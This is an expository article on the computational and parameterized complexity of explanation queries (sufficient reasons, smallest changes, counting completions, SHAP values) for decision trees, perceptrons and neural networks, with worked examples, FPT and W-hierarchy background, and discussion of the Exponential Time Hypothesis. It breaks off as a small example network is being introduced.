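# Parameterized Complexity of Explanation Queries: Which Restrictions Make Models Cheaper to Explain

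## Explanation queries and what they cost to answer

An explanation query is a precisely stated question about a trained model, such as which features of an input are enough to determine the model's output. Computer scientists study how the time needed to answer such a query grows with the size of the model. Most of these queries are hard in a formal sense for neural networks, and one natural query is hard even for decision trees. In parameterized complexity, researchers also consider other quantities, such as the depth of a network or the size of the explanation, and study which of them must stay small for the query to be answered in a manageable amount of time.

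The amount of computation a query takes matters to anyone who wants an explanation with a guarantee. Many practical tools approximate instead. KernelSHAP, a widely used method for scoring features, can handle large models, but its explanations carry no formal guarantee, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) was one of the earliest studies of how much computation exact answers take. It compared three classes of model on four queries, and later work has largely kept its definitions.

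### Three classes of model

A Boolean classifier is a function $f:\{0,1\}^n\to\{0,1\}$ that takes $n$ yes-or-no features and returns yes or no. Suppose a lender records whether an applicant has a steady income ($x_1$), collateral ($x_2$) and a guarantor ($x_3$), and approves the loan if the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two. The classifier is $f(x)=x_1\wedge(x_2\vee x_3)$. It outputs 1 on three of the eight possible inputs: $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$.

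In a decision tree, an input follows a path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf's label is the output. Each internal node tests one feature, whose value determines the branch taken. A tree for the lender tests $x_1$ at the root and outputs 0 if $x_1 = 0$. Otherwise it tests $x_2$, outputs 1 if $x_2 = 1$, and outputs the value of $x_3$ if $x_2 = 0$. A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) is more general because branches may merge, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. Merging can make the model much smaller. To decide whether an odd number of $n$ features equal 1, a decision tree needs $2^n$ leaves, while an FBDD needs about two nodes per feature, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far".

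A perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. The lender's rule is also a perceptron, since $2x_1+x_2+x_3-3\ge 0$ holds for exactly the three approved inputs.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network with layers of hidden neurons between the input and the output. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias and applies the function $\mathrm{relu}(t)=\max(0,t)$. The output neuron applies the same threshold as a perceptron. An MLP with two hidden neurons can output 1 exactly when two features differ, which no single perceptron can do. It computes $h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$, and outputs 1 if $h_1+h_2-1\ge 0$.

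### Five queries about an input

The notation $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ means the input that takes the features in a set $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. The worked examples use the lender and an approved applicant, $x=(1,1,1)$.

**Checking a sufficient reason.** A set $S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$ if its features, held at their values in $x$, fix the output whatever the other features do:

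$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x).$$

The input is $f$, $x$ and $S$, and the question is whether this holds. For the applicant, it holds for income and collateral, because the output is 1 with or without a guarantor. It does not hold for collateral and a guarantor, because the output on $(0,1,1)$ is 0.

**Finding a smallest sufficient reason.** Complexity theorists usually pose this as the yes-or-no question of whether there is a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. For the applicant, the answer is no at $k=1$ but yes at $k=2$. No single feature is sufficient because income alone fails on $(1,0,0)$, and either of the other features alone fails when income is 0.

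A sufficient reason may not be the smallest possible, even if no feature can be removed from it. Consider a rejected applicant, $(0,0,0)$, who has no income, collateral or guarantor. The lack of both collateral and a guarantor is a sufficient reason for the rejection, and neither is sufficient alone. But the lack of an income is sufficient alone, which makes it a smaller reason. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a reason subset-minimal if no feature can be removed from it, and cardinally minimal if it has the smallest possible size. Finding one kind can take far more computation than finding the other.

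**Finding the smallest change.** The problem is to decide whether some input $y$ differs from $x$ in at most $k$ features and has $f(y)\neq f(x)$. The changed features form a contrastive explanation. For the approved applicant, $k=1$ is enough, since losing the income turns approval into rejection. This query is closely related to the check for sufficiency, because $S$ is a sufficient reason exactly when changing only features outside $S$ never alters the output.

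**Counting completions** means fixing some features, leaving the rest open, and counting the ways to fill in the open ones that give output 1. With income fixed at 1 and the other two features open, the lender approves three of the four completions. Dividing the count by the total number of completions gives the probability of approval when each open feature is an independent fair coin flip.

**Computing a SHAP value.** A SHAP value gives feature $i$ a numerical score, its average contribution to the output over all sets of other features:

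$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the expectation is over a chosen distribution of inputs. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. If all eight inputs to the lender's rule are equally likely, then $v(\emptyset)=3/8$, $v(\{1\})=3/4$ and $v(\{2\})=v(\{3\})=1/2$. For the approved applicant, the sum gives income a score of $11/24$ and each of the other two features $1/12$. The scores add up to $5/8$, the difference between this applicant's output, 1, and the average output, $3/8$.

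### From "there exists" and "for all" to complexity classes

The class P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time at most proportional to a fixed power of the input size. Running any of these models on one input takes polynomial time. The queries are harder because they range over up to $2^n$ inputs, and the way they range over them determines the complexity class.

The answer to a smallest-change query is yes if there is an input $y$, close to $x$, on which the model's output differs. Finding $y$ may take a lot of computation, but anyone given $y$ can confirm the answer by running the model once. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly in this way. Checking a sufficient reason means checking that every completion gives the same output, so a single completion with a different output proves that the answer is no. Problems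 whose no-answers have such short proofs form the class coNP.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason combines the two, since the question is whether there exists a set $S$ of at most $k$ features such that, for all $z$, the output stays the same. Producing $S$ is no longer enough to show that the answer is yes, because checking that $S$ works is itself a "for all" question. Problems of this form, one "there exists" followed by one "for all", make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$. Counting completions means finding how many there are, rather than whether any exists as in the smallest-change query. Problems that count quickly checkable solutions make up the class #P. Complexity theorists widely believe that P, NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ grow strictly harder in that order, and that #P is harder still.

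A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The terms are used the same way for the other classes. For the yes-or-no queries, a hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% and reported the proof of an algebraic analogue (Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

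NP-hardness does not prove that a problem takes exponential time, and this distinction matters more now that *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Little has changed in practice so far. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm in the same week, and Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

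### The 2020 results

Barceló and colleagues placed four of the five queries for each class of model:

| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

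The easy entries for FBDDs come from algorithms that process the diagram node by node. One algorithm checks a sufficient reason by deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed features and testing whether all the leaves still within reach have the same label. Another finds the smallest change by working up from the leaves, giving each node a value equal to the fewest feature changes needed to reach a different output from there. A leaf has value 0 if its label differs from the current output and infinity otherwise. An internal node's value is the smaller of the value of the child on the branch that $x$ follows and one plus the value of the other child. In the lender's tree, with the approved applicant, the node for $x_3$ has value 1, the node for $x_2$ has value 2, and the root has value 1 because its other branch leads straight to rejection. Counting works upwards in much the same way.

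Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even when the FBDD is a plain decision tree. Checking sufficiency takes polynomial time on a tree, which lowers the query from $\Sigma_2^p$ to NP, but the difficulty of choosing among sets of features remains. The hardness proof reduces from the dominating-set problem on directed acyclic graphs, where the task is to choose at most $k$ vertices so that every other vertex has an incoming edge from a chosen one. Each vertex becomes a feature, and the input to explain has every feature set to 1. The tree tests the features one after another. When a feature is 0, the tree branches to a subtree that accepts only if some vertex with an edge into the current one has the value 1. A set of features then guarantees acceptance exactly when the corresponding vertices dominate the graph.

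An algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason by starting with all the features and dropping one whenever the remaining ones still suffice. On a decision tree each check takes linear time, so the whole procedure is fast. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) contrasts this with a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest reason unless P = NP. For the rejected applicant $(0,0,0)$, the procedure ends with two features if it drops the income first, and with one if it drops either of the others first.

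### Why perceptrons are easy to search but hard to count

In a perceptron, each feature contributes to the total independently, so we can sort the features by importance instead of searching through sets of them. For an input with output 1, the importance of feature $i$ is $w_i$ if $x_i=1$ and $-w_i$ if $x_i=0$, which is the amount the total falls when the feature flips. We can check whether $k$ flips can change the output by flipping the $k$ features with the greatest positive importance and running the model once. If the output stays the same, no other choice of $k$ features can change it.

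The same ordering gives a smallest sufficient reason. Leaving a feature open lowers the worst possible total by the feature's importance, or not at all if the importance is negative, so it is best to fix the most important features first. For the approved applicant, the importances are 2, 1 and 1. Fixing only the income leaves a worst-case total of $2-3=-1$, which is too low. Fixing one more feature raises it to $3-3=0$, which is just enough, so the smallest reason has two features, as before.

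The ordering doesn't help with counting completions, because the number of completions above the threshold depends on how all the weights combine. The hardness proof uses the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is to count the subsets of a list of whole numbers whose sum is within a limit. The difficulty comes from large numbers. Barceló and colleagues also show that if the weights are integers small enough to write in unary, as a row of strokes, a standard dynamic-programming algorithm counts the completions in polynomial time. Even with large weights, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a perceptron to any chosen relative accuracy, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for MLPs.

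### Why MLPs are hard

ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates, and an MLP can therefore contain any Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates). On inputs that are 0 or 1, the three gates translate as follows:

- NOT is $\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$.
- AND of $m$ inputs is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+\dots+x_m-(m-1))$, which equals 1 only if every input is 1.
- OR is a combination of the other two, since "$a$ or $b$" means "not (not $a$ and not $b$)".

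The result needs a few changes to become a proper MLP. Where a connection skips a layer, neurons that copy their input fill the gap, and connections with weight zero link any unconnected neurons in adjacent layers. A final neuron computes $2x-1$ and applies the threshold. The translation takes polynomial time, so the network is at most polynomially larger than the circuit.

Hard problems about logical formulas can therefore be turned into queries about networks. A formula is true under every assignment exactly when the network built from it outputs 1 on a chosen input and the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output. Recognising such formulas is coNP-complete, and so is checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. To show that finding the smallest change is hard, Barceló and colleagues start from the vertex-cover problem, which asks for a set of at most $k$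 vertices that includes an endpoint of every edge in a graph. They give each vertex a feature and build a network that outputs 1 if every edge has at least one endpoint set to 1. The network outputs 0 on the all-zeros input, and changing that output with at most $k$ flips means finding a vertex cover of at most $k$ vertices. The hardness of counting completions comes from counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and that of finding the smallest sufficient reason comes from a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem about the shortest partial assignments that make a formula true.

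### SHAP values

SHAP values were not among the four queries in the 2020 comparison, but their complexity follows that of counting when the features are independent. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing them is then exactly as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as computing the model's expected output. The scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the expected output, so the expected output can be computed from the scores. Computing the scores from expected outputs relies on the sums of $v(S)$ over all sets $S$ of each size from 0 to $n$. Shifting every feature's probability towards its value in $x$ by some amount and recomputing the expected output gives one linear equation in these $n+1$ sums, so $n+1$ different shifts give enough equations to solve for them.

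SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, but computing them is #P-hard for perceptrons and MLPs, because computing the expected output of these models includes a hard counting problem. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the same hardness for logistic regression, which data scientists often consider simple. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) extends the polynomial-time result, for uniformly distributed inputs, to a class of circuits that can be exponentially more compact than FBDDs.

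Much here depends on whether the features are independent. The formula above conditions on the known features, whereas practical tools such as KernelSHAP usually draw the missing features without regard to the known ones. The two versions agree when features are independent. Marzouk and colleagues show that when the distribution comes from a finite dataset, the conditional version is NP-hard even for decision trees, while the other can be computed in polynomial time.

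### What makes a query hard

Barceló and colleagues used their results to compare the classes, counting a class as more interpretable for a given query if the query is easier to answer on it. They do not present this as the definitive notion of interpretability. By this standard, FBDDs are more interpretable than MLPs for every query, which agrees with common opinion, while either FBDDs or perceptrons can be more interpretable, depending on the query.

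The MLP column is of limited help to someone with a particular network to explain. Each entry concerns the worst case over all networks, and the proofs use networks constructed to encode a graph or a formula. A trained network may be much easier to explain, for instance because it is narrow or because a short explanation happens to exist. But the classical analysis combines the number of features, the layers, the widths, the digits of the weights and the bound $k$ into a single input size, so it doesn't show which of them the difficulty depends on. It doesn't even separate shallow networks from deep ones, since all the hardness proofs for MLPs work with a small, fixed number of layers. An effect of depth appeared only in the parameterized analysis.

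Later results suggest that these distinctions exist. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied models that add up a separate function of each feature. A smallest sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time when every feature takes its values from a short fixed list, even if the separate functions are neural networks. The same query is coNP-hard when the features take values from large ranges of whole numbers. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that SHAP values for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, can be computed efficiently if width and sparsity are fixed, but that fixing the depth does not make the computation efficient.

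## Fixed-parameter tractability and how to test for it

Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed parameterized complexity starting in the early 1990s. Each problem instance comes with a number $k$, the parameter, such as the number of features in an explanation. The aim is to determine whether the steep growth in running time comes from $k$ alone. If it does, large models are manageable as long as $k$ is small.

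### Vertex Cover and Clique

Vertex Cover and Clique illustrate the difference. In Vertex Cover, the task is to decide whether a graph has a set of at most $k$ vertices that together touch every edge. In Clique, it is to decide whether a graph has $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another. Both are NP-complete, so they belong to the same class in the classical theory.

Take a graph with the vertices $a,b,c,d,e$ and the edges $ab$, $ac$, $bc$, $cd$ and $ce$, and suppose that $k=2$. Any vertex cover must contain $a$ or $b$ because of the edge $ab$, so an algorithm can try each in turn:

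- With $a$ in the cover, the edges $bc$, $cd$ and $ce$ remain. The edge $bc$ calls for $b$ or $c$. Adding $b$ leaves $cd$ and $ce$ uncovered with no choices left, while adding $c$ covers everything, so $\{a,c\}$ is a vertex cover.
- With $b$ in the cover, the edges $ac$, $cd$ and $ce$ remain. Adding $a$ fails for the same reason as before, and adding $c$ gives the cover $\{b,c\}$.

These choices form a search tree. Every level adds one vertex to the cover, so the tree has at most $k$ levels of branching and $2^k$ leaves. At each node the algorithm scans the graph for an uncovered edge, which takes about $n$ steps for a graph with $n$ vertices and few edges per vertex. The whole search takes about $2^k\cdot n$ steps.

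The obvious algorithm for Clique checks every set of $k$ vertices, which takes about $n^k$ steps. A search tree does not work as well here. Two vertices without an edge between them, such as $a$ and $d$, cannot both be in a clique, so the algorithm can branch on which one to leave out. But it has to leave out $n-k$ vertices in all, so the tree can be $n-k$ levels deep. Methods based on matrix multiplication lower the exponent, but the exponent still grows with $k$.

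For a graph with 10,000 vertices, the approximate numbers of steps are:

| $k$ | Vertex Cover, $2^k\cdot n$ | Clique, $n^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.2\times10^5$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 10 | $1.0\times10^7$ | $10^{40}$ |
| 20 | $1.0\times10^{10}$ | $10^{80}$ |

At a billion steps per second, the search tree takes about ten seconds for $k=20$, while checking every set takes about 3,000 years for $k=5$. The order of the vertices in a set does not matter, so a program needs to check only $n^k/k!$ sets, but this still takes 26 years.

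### FPT and XP

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves every instance in time

$$f(k)\cdot n^c,$$

where $n$ is the input size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ is any computable function. The function $f$ may grow very fast, but the exponent of $n$ must not depend on $k$. Vertex Cover is FPT with $f(k)=2^k$. If a problem has several parameters, $k$ stands for their sum.

The class XP contains the problems solvable in time $n^{f(k)}$. For each fixed $k$ this is polynomial, but the degree can rise as $k$ grows. Clique is in XP. The smallest-change query is also in XP for any model that runs in polynomial time, if $k$ is the number of features that may change. An algorithm can flip each set of at most $k$ of the $n$ features and run the model each time, which takes about $n^k$ runs. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is also in XP, because there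 are about $n^k$ sets of at most $k$ features to try and each check takes linear time.

Whether a query is FPT depends on both the problem and the parameter. For example, the smallest-change query is FPT when the parameter is the total number of features, $n$, because an algorithm can run the model on all $2^n$ inputs.

### The W-hierarchy

To show that a problem is probably not FPT, complexity theorists show that it is at least as hard as problems for which no one has found an FPT algorithm. They sort these problems into classes called W[1], W[2] and so on, which make up the W-hierarchy. The classes are defined using weighted circuit satisfaction, the problem of deciding, given a Boolean circuit and a number $k$, whether some input with exactly $k$ ones makes the circuit output 1.

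The difficulty depends on the circuit's gates. A gate is small if it has at most a fixed number of inputs, usually two, and large otherwise. The weft of a circuit is the greatest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. W[$t$] contains every problem that has an fpt-reduction (defined below) to weighted circuit satisfaction for circuits of constant depth and weft at most $t$.

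Clique translates into circuits of weft 1. Each vertex becomes an input, and for each pair of vertices without an edge the circuit checks that at least one of the two is 0. The graph above has five such pairs, which give

$$(\bar a\vee\bar d)\wedge(\bar a\vee\bar e)\wedge(\bar b\vee\bar d)\wedge(\bar b\vee\bar e)\wedge(\bar d\vee\bar e).$$

The only satisfying assignment with three ones sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 1, and these vertices form the graph's only clique of size 3. Every OR gate has two inputs however large the graph is, so only the AND gate is large.

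The task in Dominating Set is to find at most $k$ vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. Its circuit needs one OR gate per vertex, whose inputs are that vertex and its neighbours. In a bigger graph these gates can have many inputs, and they feed into a large AND gate, so the weft is 2. Clique is W[1]-complete and Dominating Set is W[2]-complete, so each is among the hardest problems in its class.

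Another W[1]-complete problem, deciding whether a nondeterministic machine can reach an accepting state within $k$ steps, gives a reason to think that these problems are not FPT. If the machine has $n$ options at each step, there are $n^k$ possible runs. An FPT algorithm would have to find an accepting run in any such machine without trying most of them, and the machine's program can be almost anything.

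### Problems that stay hard at a constant parameter value

Some problems are not even known to be in XP. Graph colouring is the problem of deciding whether $k$ colours are enough to give every vertex a different colour from its neighbours. It is NP-complete for $k=3$, where an XP algorithm would take polynomial time, so no XP algorithm exists unless P = NP. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard at some constant value of the parameter. The class para-NP contains the problems that are in NP at every constant value.

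Each class has a "co-" counterpart that relates to it as coNP does to NP. The counterpart of the smallest-change query is whether a model's output is robust, meaning that no change of at most $k$ features alters it. An algorithm for either query also solves the other, with yes and no swapped, so co-W[1]-hardness is as strong evidence against an FPT algorithm as W[1]-hardness.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for an MLP is para-coNP-hard when the parameter is the explanation's size $k$. Even when $k=0$, deciding whether the empty set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. Asking only for very short explanations therefore doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

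Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, set out how the classes fit together:

$$\mathrm{P}\subseteq\mathrm{FPT}\subseteq\mathrm{W}[1]\subseteq\mathrm{W}[2]\subseteq\cdots\subseteq\mathrm{XP}\cap\text{para-NP}\subseteq\text{para-NP}.$$

Complexity theorists believe that every class in this chain is strictly larger than the one before it, but they can prove only some of this. P is strictly smaller than FPT because, when the parameter is the length of the whole input, every solvable problem is in FPT, including problems that provably take exponential time. Downey and Fellows proved that FPT is strictly smaller than XP. The separations FPT ≠ W[1], W[1] ≠ W[2] and so on are conjectures.

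FPT ≠ W[1] is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP. It implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, all the classes from FPT to para-NP are equal. Nobody has shown the converse, so even a proof of P ≠ NP might not settle whether Clique is fixed-parameter tractable.

Both conjectures were still open in late November 2026, after a series of AI-generated proofs in nearby areas. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation that AI might settle P versus NP next. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it again when the algebraic analogue was proved. Molter (2026), *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* still assumes FPT ≠ W[1].

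### Reductions that preserve the parameter

An ordinary polynomial-time reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another with the same answers. An fpt-reduction does the same for parameterized problems, turning $(x,k)$ into $(x',k')$. It differs from an ordinary reduction in two ways:

- It may take time $f(k)\cdot|x|^c$ instead of strictly polynomial time.
- The new parameter must satisfy $k'\le g(k)$ for some function $g$, so it may depend on the old parameter but not on the size of the input.

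The limit on $k'$ makes hardness carry over. Suppose an FPT algorithm solves the target problem in time $h(k')\cdot|x'|^c$. If $k'\le g(k)$, the factor $h(k')$ is bounded by a function of $k$ alone, so the original problem is also FPT. If $k'$ grows with the input, $h(k')$ may be exponential in the input size, and the algorithm no longer shows that the original problem is FPT.

The standard reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover violates this condition. It replaces the graph with its complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. The vertices of a clique have no edges between them in the complement, so the remaining vertices form a vertex cover of the complement. The original graph has a clique of size $k$ exactly when the complement has a vertex cover of size $n-k$. In the five-vertex example, the clique $\{a,b,c\}$ corresponds to the cover $\{d,e\}$ of the edges $ad$,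 $ae$, $bd$, $be$ and $de$.

This reduction proves that Vertex Cover is NP-hard, but the new parameter is $n-k$, which depends on $n$. To find a clique of five vertices in a graph of 10,000, we would have to search for a cover of 9,995 vertices, and the search tree could have $2^{9995}$ leaves. If the reduction satisfied the condition, Clique would be FPT and FPT would equal W[1].

A reduction can also satisfy the condition without proving fixed-parameter hardness. The reduction from Vertex Cover that Barceló and colleagues used for the smallest-change query on MLPs leaves $k$ unchanged, so it is an fpt-reduction. But Vertex Cover is itself FPT, so the reduction does not rule out that the query is FPT too.

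Starting from Dominating Set gives a stronger result. Let the network have one feature $x_v$ and one hidden neuron per vertex $v$, and let $N[v]$ be the set containing $v$ and its neighbours:

$$h_v=\mathrm{relu}\Bigl(1-\sum_{u\in N[v]}x_u\Bigr),\qquad \text{output 1 if } -\sum_v h_v\ge 0.$$

The neuron $h_v$ is 1 if no vertex in $N[v]$ is switched on, and 0 otherwise. On the all-zeros input, every hidden neuron is 1 and the network outputs 0. The output changes only when every hidden neuron is 0, which happens exactly when the switched-on vertices form a dominating set. So changing the output with at most $k$ flips is equivalent to finding a dominating set of at most $k$ vertices. The parameter stays the same, so the smallest-change query is W[2]-hard for MLPs when $k$ is the parameter, even for networks with one hidden layer.

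### How a few theorems settle many combinations

Most models have several quantities that could serve as parameters, and any set of them could be small at once. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) consider seven properties of a network, including its depth, width and largest weight, and the same seven properties of the part of the network that answers the query. These fourteen parameters have 16,383 non-empty subsets. Ordyniak and colleagues count 2,304 combinations of model, query and parameters in their analysis.

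Two rules from Todd Wareham's 1999 doctoral thesis keep the work manageable:

- If a problem is FPT for a set of parameters, it is FPT for every larger set that contains them.
- If a problem is not FPT for a set of parameters, it is not FPT for any smaller set taken from them.

A problem that is fixed-parameter tractable for one set of parameters remains so when more are added, because the same algorithm still works and its running time doesn't depend on the new parameters. Hardness for a set of parameters therefore implies hardness for each of its subsets, since an FPT algorithm for a subset would also be one for the full set. So a W[1]-hardness proof for ten parameters combined rules out FPT algorithms for all 1,023 non-empty subsets of those ten, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

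The smallest-change query for MLPs shows how far two results can go. Let the parameters be the number of changes $k$, the depth $d$ and the number of features $n$. The network for Dominating Set has one hidden layer whatever the size of the graph, so the query is W[2]-hard for $k$ and $d$ together. By the rule for hardness, neither $k$ alone nor $d$ alone is enough. The query is FPT for $n$ alone, by trying all inputs, and adding $k$, $d$ or both keeps it so. The two results cover every combination:

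| Parameters | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ and $d$ | W[2]-hard | Dominating Set |
| $k$ | W[2]-hard | removing $d$ |
| $d$ | not FPT unless FPT = W[1] | removing $k$ |
| $n$ | FPT | trying all inputs |
| $n$ with $k$, $d$ or both | FPT | adding parameters |

The rules do not work in the other direction. Hardness for $k$ alone would leave open whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for $k$ and $d$ together. The proof above covers both cases only because the network stays shallow as the graph grows. Researchers therefore try to keep as many quantities as possible small or constant in a hardness construction, and to use as few parameters as possible in an algorithm.

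### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis added

W[1]-hardness indicates that the exponent of $n$ must grow with $k$, but not how fast. An algorithm for Clique that took $n^{\sqrt k}$ steps would not contradict FPT ≠ W[1]. For $n=10{,}000$ and $k=20$, it would take about $10^{18}$ steps, while an $n^k$ algorithm would take $10^{80}$.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), if true, rules out such improvements. It states that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. This implies that no algorithm solves Clique in time $f(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$, where $o(k)$ means any exponent that grows more slowly than $k$, so checking every set of $k$ vertices is close to the best possible method. ETH also rules out algorithms for Vertex Cover with $2^{o(k)}$ in place of $2^k$.

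The argument for Clique uses graph colouring. Under ETH, deciding whether a graph with $m$ vertices can be coloured with three colours takes time exponential in $m$. We divide the graph's vertices into $k$ equal groups and build a new graph with one vertex for each valid colouring of each group. Each group has at most $3^{m/k}$ colourings. We join two vertices of the new graph if they come from different groups and their combined colouring is valid. A clique of size $k$ then contains one colouring per group, and together these colour the whole original graph. The new graph has at most $N=k\cdot3^{m/k}$ vertices, so an algorithm for Clique that took $N^{\sqrt k}$ steps would solve the colouring problem in about $k^{\sqrt k}\cdot3^{m/\sqrt k}$ steps. Choosing a large enough $k$ makes the exponent $m/\sqrt k$ smaller than any fixed fraction of $m$, so such an algorithm would contradict ETH.

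The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted ETH beats this bound only slightly. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot 2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is smaller than $n$ by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, which grows very slowly. At $n=2^{100}$ the factor is only about 1.5, ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$. Simpler proofs soon followed, including one that Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the original announcements.

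Szeider points out that the refutation of ETH removes the justification for every lower bound that assumed it, though Fortnow notes that the bounds may still be true. The refutation does not imply an FPT algorithm for Clique, and it does not affect W[1]-hardness results, which assume only FPT ≠ W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues, for example, base their hardness results on P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. But ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], so that conjecture has lost one argument in its favour.

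Researchers have begun to look for replacements. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests assuming that for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $O(2^{n^c})$. This assumption is consistent with the new algorithms, but it is much weaker, and the colouring argument above does not work with it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites another proposal, the $k\times k$ Clique Hypothesis. Molter instead recovers older lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] and proves seven new ones, by showing that a fast enough algorithm for the problem would make Clique FPT.

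We can also show that a running time is hard to improve by stating what a faster algorithm would achieve, without assuming that one is impossible. Siam (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, studies sets of at most $k$ variables in a logical formula such that fixing them, in any way, leaves a formula with a simple tree-like structure (treewidth 1). Siam finds such a set in time $2^{2^{O(k)}}$ multiplied by the length of the formula. A substantially better dependence on $k$ would give an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than even OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the double exponential is hard to improve. The same problem is W[1]-hard for treewidth 2 or any higher fixed value, which shows how sharp the boundary of FPT can be.

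### Testing a query and a parameter

Given a query and a parameter, four questions establish how much a small parameter value helps.

1. **Is the query NP-hard or coNP-hard at a constant parameter value?** If so, keeping the parameter at that value does not make the query tractable, and there is no XP or FPT algorithm unless P = NP. The remaining options are to add another parameter, change the query or accept approximate answers. It is worth checking smaller constants, since colouring with two colours is easy although colouring with three is NP-complete.

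2. **Is it in XP?** The usual proof is an algorithm that tries every set of $k$ features, rules or neurons. This can be good enough for very small $k$. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million ways to change exactly two of them, but about 170 billion ways to change three. Failing to find a hardness proof at a constant value does not show that a problem is in XP, so this question needs an algorithm of its own.

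3. **Is it W[1]-hard?** The usual proof is an fpt-reduction from a problem such as Clique or Dominating Set. It justifies giving up on an algorithm with running time $f(k)\cdot n^c$ for this parameter, and it is a reason to distrust a published one. Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, found a flaw in a 2015 algorithm for a problem in game theory and showed that any algorithm with the claimed running time would imply FPT = W[1]. W[1]-hardness does not rule out an XP algorithm, fast answers on typical models, or an FPT algorithm that uses an additional parameter.

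4. **Is it FPT?** A proof can be a direct algorithm, such as a search tree, or a general theorem that supplies an algorithm for any query expressible in a certain logic. An FPT result means that the exponent of the model's size stays fixed as the parameter grows. Whether the algorithm is fast enough to run also depends on $f$. With $f(k)=2^k$, a parameter value of 20 multiplies the running time by about a million. With $f(k)=2^{2^k}$, a value of 5 already multiplies it by about four billion.

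## Stating the query and choosing the parameters

"Which neurons produce this answer?" is too vague for a complexity analysis. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons with the connections among them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the usual aim as finding a minimal part of the model's computational graph that is responsible for a specific behaviour. "Responsible" could mean that the neurons give the same answer on their own, or that the network fails without them. "Minimal" also has several meanings, and the behaviour could be the answer to one input or to all of them. Each choice gives a different computational problem, and some are much harder than others.

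### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider an MLP with two yes-or-no inputs, four hidden neurons and one output:

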